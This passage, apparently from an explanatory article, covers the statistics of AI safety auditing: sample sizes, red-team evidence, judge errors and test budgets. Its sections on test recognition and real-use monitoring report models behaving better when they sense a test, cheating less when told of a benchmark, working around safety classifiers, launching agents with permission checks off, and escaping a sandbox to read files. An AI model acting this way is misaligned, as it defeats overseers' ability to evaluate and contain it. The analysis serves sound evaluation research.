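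An auditor who rejects any model that gives a harmful response will reject many models whose true rate of harmful responses is below the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and a model's true rate is 0.01%, the model has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful response in 2,995 tests. Allowing one harmful response raises the number of tests needed for the same limit to about 4,740, but lowers the chance of rejecting this model to 8%.

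### How much a clean result should change a decision

Kaur measures evidence as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under an unacceptable harm rate divided by its probability under an acceptable one. Kaur works at a security company's lab, APIsec Research Labs, but the formulas are simple and recomputing the main figures gives the same answers.

A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of passing 313 prompts, the size of the StrongREJECT benchmark, without a harmful response. If the acceptable rate is half as high, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

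(0.999/0.9995)^313 = 0.86.

An auditor who started with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unacceptable only from 50% to 46%.

The ratio a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start even, this requires a ratio of 0.01, or 9,204 clean prompts when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the odds start at 1 to 9, it requires 4,813 clean prompts. These numbers are higher than the rule of three gives because an acceptable model also produces some harmful responses, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

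Comparing two models is harder still. To detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, an auditor needs about 3,680 prompts for each model. Testing each model on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives only 23% power.

Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.07 times as likely at a harmful-response rate of 1% as at 0.5%, and exactly one harmful response is 0.15 times as likely. Both results favour the lower rate, because even the safer model would give 2.6 harmful responses on average. If the higher rate is still double the lower, one harmful response in 520 counts against a model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

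Kaur also concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify safety against very rare harms, assuming that no one could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%. At the prices above, 100,000 short tests would cost only about $4,800, so a large developer could run many more if it had enough good prompts.

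### What a red team adds

A skilled attacker can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign is one ninth as likely against an unsafe model as against a safe one. Getting the same ratio from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%.

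If the same campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure is still two thirds as probable against an unsafe model as against a safe one. Five failed campaigns then provide less evidence than one did before. A success provides almost no evidence, because it is only 1.06 times as probable against an unsafe model. A report that a red team "succeeds 90% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without the team's success rate against safe models.

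Kaur made up these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to measure. To measure them, the red team would have to attack some models known to have the flaw and others known to be free of it. If it succeeded in nine of ten campaigns against flawed models, its true success rate could still be as low as 56%. At that rate, the ratio for a failed campaign would be about one half instead of one ninth. AuditBench could supply the flawed models but not the clean ones.

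A red-teaming campaign counts as only one trial, even if it is hundreds of prompts long, because the attacker chooses each prompt after reading the earlier responses. Another independent trial requires starting over, preferably with a different attacker.

### Repeats and near-copies

Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, and auditors may sample several responses to each prompt. If one response to a request is harmful, the other responses to that request are more likely to be harmful too.

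Suppose that an auditor samples m responses to each prompt, that each verdict has variance σ², and that any two verdicts on the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of harmful responses to one prompt is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. With 100 prompts, 50 responses to each and a correlation of 0.2 between responses to the same prompt, the design effect is 10.8, so the 5,000 responses are equivalent to about 460 independent ones. Sampling more responses to the same 100 prompts cannot raise the effective sample size above 500.

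Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide to what a clean result excludes. In this example, an auditor who ignored the correlation would use the rule of three and get an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate. If a few prompts fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail, the correlation is about 0.2 and the true limit is 0.59%. If the failure probability instead follows a beta distribution across prompts, with the same correlation, the limit is 0.27%.

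*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's responses to the same harmful request vary. The study sent 876 requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, collecting one response for each of 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A judge classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one verdict. For the other requests, all 20 responses received the same verdict, so one response would have been enough to determine it.

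The variation depended heavily on the subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common verdict covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses for 89% of the 112 requests about copyright, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. A single correlation for a whole benchmark could therefore be badly wrong for a particular harm.

Larsen recommends as many as ten responses per prompt when combining results from several temperatures into one verdict. This makes sense for an auditor who wants to classify each prompt correctly, but usually not for one who wants to estimate an overall harm rate.

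Reports often leave out the information readers need to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the harm rate per response.

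### Mistakes by the judge

The rule of three also assumes that the judge never flags a safe model's responses. A judge that sometimes flags harmless responses creates a nonzero baseline, and the auditor has to detect a rise above it. The table shows how many tests it takes to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from zero if the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and the audit has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss.

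| Harmless responses that the judge flags | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,115 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 |
| 1% | 207,000 |
| 5% | 1.05 million |

Checking the flags by hand is much cheaper than running more tests. If the judge flags 1% of harmless responses, 5,115 tests produce about 51 mistaken flags, plus about five correct ones if the model is unsafe. A careful reader could check all 56 and remove the mistakes, which would save about 200,000 tests.

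Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal the harmful ones that the judge missed. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful responses, the upper limit on their rate after a clean result rises from 3/n to 3/(0.9n). The auditor has to measure this detection rate by testing the judge on responses already known to be harmful.

Judges can disagree often enough to matter. Larsen's two language-model judges gave the same verdict 89% of the time. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B received more than one verdict on 81 requests, and the judge alone caused the difference in at least nine of them.

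### Tests that the model recognises

A clean result is weak evidence about deployment if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests and always behaves well in those. If recognition is unrelated to how good an opportunity the test offers for misbehaviour, 10,000 clean tests are equivalent to 5,700 unrecognised ones, and the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate rises from 0.03% to 0.053%. But if the model recognises precisely the tests that offer the best opportunities, no number of tests gives an upper limit for deployment.

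The 43% comes from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator model examined the internals of the audited model, and a judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

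A model's belief that it is being tested could bias an audit in either direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes cases in which the model privately treated a situation as a test and behaved well. It also describes cases in which the model appeared to believe that it was in a fake environment designed to see whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. An audit could therefore overestimate some kinds of harm.

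Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested provide more direct evidence. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of that awareness and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The effect on other evaluations was limited.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a small experiment on a newer model. In a test environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a model inferred that it was in a benchmark without being told, its cheating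 could look about five times rarer than it is.

Models from other developers recognise tests too. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an outside evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

### What real budgets could exclude

Anthropic's broadest behavioural test is an automated audit in which one model investigates another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the result. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's method for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. It also checked 500 transcripts of chemical and biological tests and 300 of cybersecurity tests for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

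The table shows the upper limit each budget would put on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared, if the tests were independent and the judge perfect. It also includes OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

| Audit | Tests | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, by session | 2,300 | 0.13% |
| Mythos Preview, by scenario | 1,150 | 0.26% |
| Mythos 5.1, by session | 4,100 | 0.073% |
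| Mythos 5.1, by scenario | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| Mythos 5.1, sandbagging on chemical and biological tests | 500 | 0.60% |
| Mythos 5.1, sandbagging on cybersecurity tests | 300 | 0.99% |
| OpenAI's coding simulation | 54,000 | 0.0055% |

The per-scenario figures are safer for Anthropic's audits because two sessions based on the same scenario are not independent. Even these figures are too low for a behaviour that could arise in only a few scenarios. If only 50 of the 2,100 scenarios gave the model a chance to commit a certain kind of fraud, finding none would rule out only rates above 5.8% in those 50.

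These limits all apply to behaviour in the test scenarios, not in ordinary use. Anthropic wrote most of its scenarios by hand to provoke revealing behaviour, and it uses the scores mainly to compare models. It lists gaps in the audit, including very long tasks, languages other than English and several models working together. It also says that an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation is that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations.

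Monitoring real use can detect much rarer behaviour than an audit can. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In fewer than 0.001%, the model wrote scripts to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off. An audit of 4,100 independent sessions has a 34% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000, and a 4% chance if it occurs in one in 100,000. However, monitoring reveals a problem only once the model is already doing real work.

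One outside tester found a rare problem before release. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in the tester's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The tester would probably have missed this with only a few hundred trials. The tester then searched older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing.

Public contests produce far more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, or about 82,000 per agent, and more than 60,000 succeeded. If one agent had resisted all of its attacks, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one in 27,000 on the attack success rate, but participants tend to reuse and adapt successful attacks, so the effective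 number of trials was much smaller. The contest was better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating how often ordinary users would encounter them.

### Dividing 10,000 tests

An auditor who draws 10,000 tests at random from real traffic and finds no harm can exclude harm rates above 0.03%. Splitting the tests among random sampling, targeted search and repeats usually works better, because each has diminishing returns.

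Suppose that the auditor suspects ten risky subjects, each of which makes up 0.1% of traffic, and has 50 borderline prompts left over from an earlier audit. The model may have one of four faults:

- **Widespread fault.** The model gives a harmful response to 0.05% of ordinary requests.
- **Suspected subject.** It gives a harmful response to 2% of requests on one of the ten subjects.
- **Unsuspected subject.** It does the same on an equally common subject that is not on the auditor's list.
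- **Unreliable refusal.** It usually refuses one of the borderline prompts but gives a harmful response 10% of the time.

The mixed plan uses 6,000 random prompts, 300 prompts on each suspected subject, and 20 responses to each borderline prompt. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

| Plan | Widespread fault | Suspected subject | Unsuspected subject | Unreliable refusal |
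|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 99% | 18% | 18% | About 0 |
| All targeted | 0 | Almost 100% | 0 | 0 |
| All repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 | Almost 100% |
| Mixed | 95% | 99.8% | 11% | 88% |

The mixed plan is four percentage points less likely than random sampling alone to find the widespread fault, and seven points less likely to find the one on the unsuspected subject, where no plan does well. But it is very likely to find either of the faults that random sampling would probably miss.

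The best split between random and targeted tests depends on how bad each harm would be. If all 6,000 random tests are clean, a service that gives a million responses a day could still give up to about 500 harmful responses a day to ordinary requests. If all 3,000 targeted tests are clean, it could still give up to about ten a day across the ten suspected subjects combined.

To minimise the worst damage that a clean audit could miss, the auditor should give each group of requests a number of tests proportional to

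its share of traffic × the severity of a harmful response.

To limit the worst damage an undetected fault could do, each group of requests should get tests in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the severity of a harmful response in that group. If one group has fewer tests than this, an undetected fault there could do more damage than one elsewhere, so moving tests to it lowers the worst case. Suppose there are 9,000 tests, and ordinary requests make up 99% of traffic and requests on suspected subjects 1%. Giving 6,000 tests to ordinary requests and 3,000 to suspected subjects is right if a harmful response on a suspected subject is about 50 times as bad as one on an ordinary request. If it is 1,000 times as bad, about 8,200 tests should go to the suspected subjects.

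The random prompts should come from real traffic rather than a benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur found no large public collection of those.

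### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. A common target for aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level.

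Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers know little about a system in advance, then after a long run without failure it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

The same calculation works for a language model. If an auditor initially considers every harm rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after n clean tests the probability that the next m responses will also be harmless is

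(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If an auditor starts out treating all harm rates as equally likely, then after any large number of clean tests, the probability that the same number of further responses will all be harmless is about one half. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the next million responses will all be harmless is only about 1%. An auditor who already had good reason to expect a very low harm rate would be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those earlier reasons rather than the tests.

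Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run millions of short tests in parallel. Three billion tests would cost about $144 million at the prices above. But users can send a language model almost anything, whereas aircraft engineers can describe flight conditions fairly well.

Adding safeguards can get around the limit only if the model and the safeguards fail independently. If they do, a model that gives one harmful response in 1,000 and a filter that misses one harmful response in 1,000 would together let through one harmful response in a million, and the auditor could check each part with a few thousand tests. Butler and Finelli considered the equivalent plan for aircraft, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail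 on the same inputs. Showing by testing that such joint failures are rare enough takes as many tests as checking the whole system.
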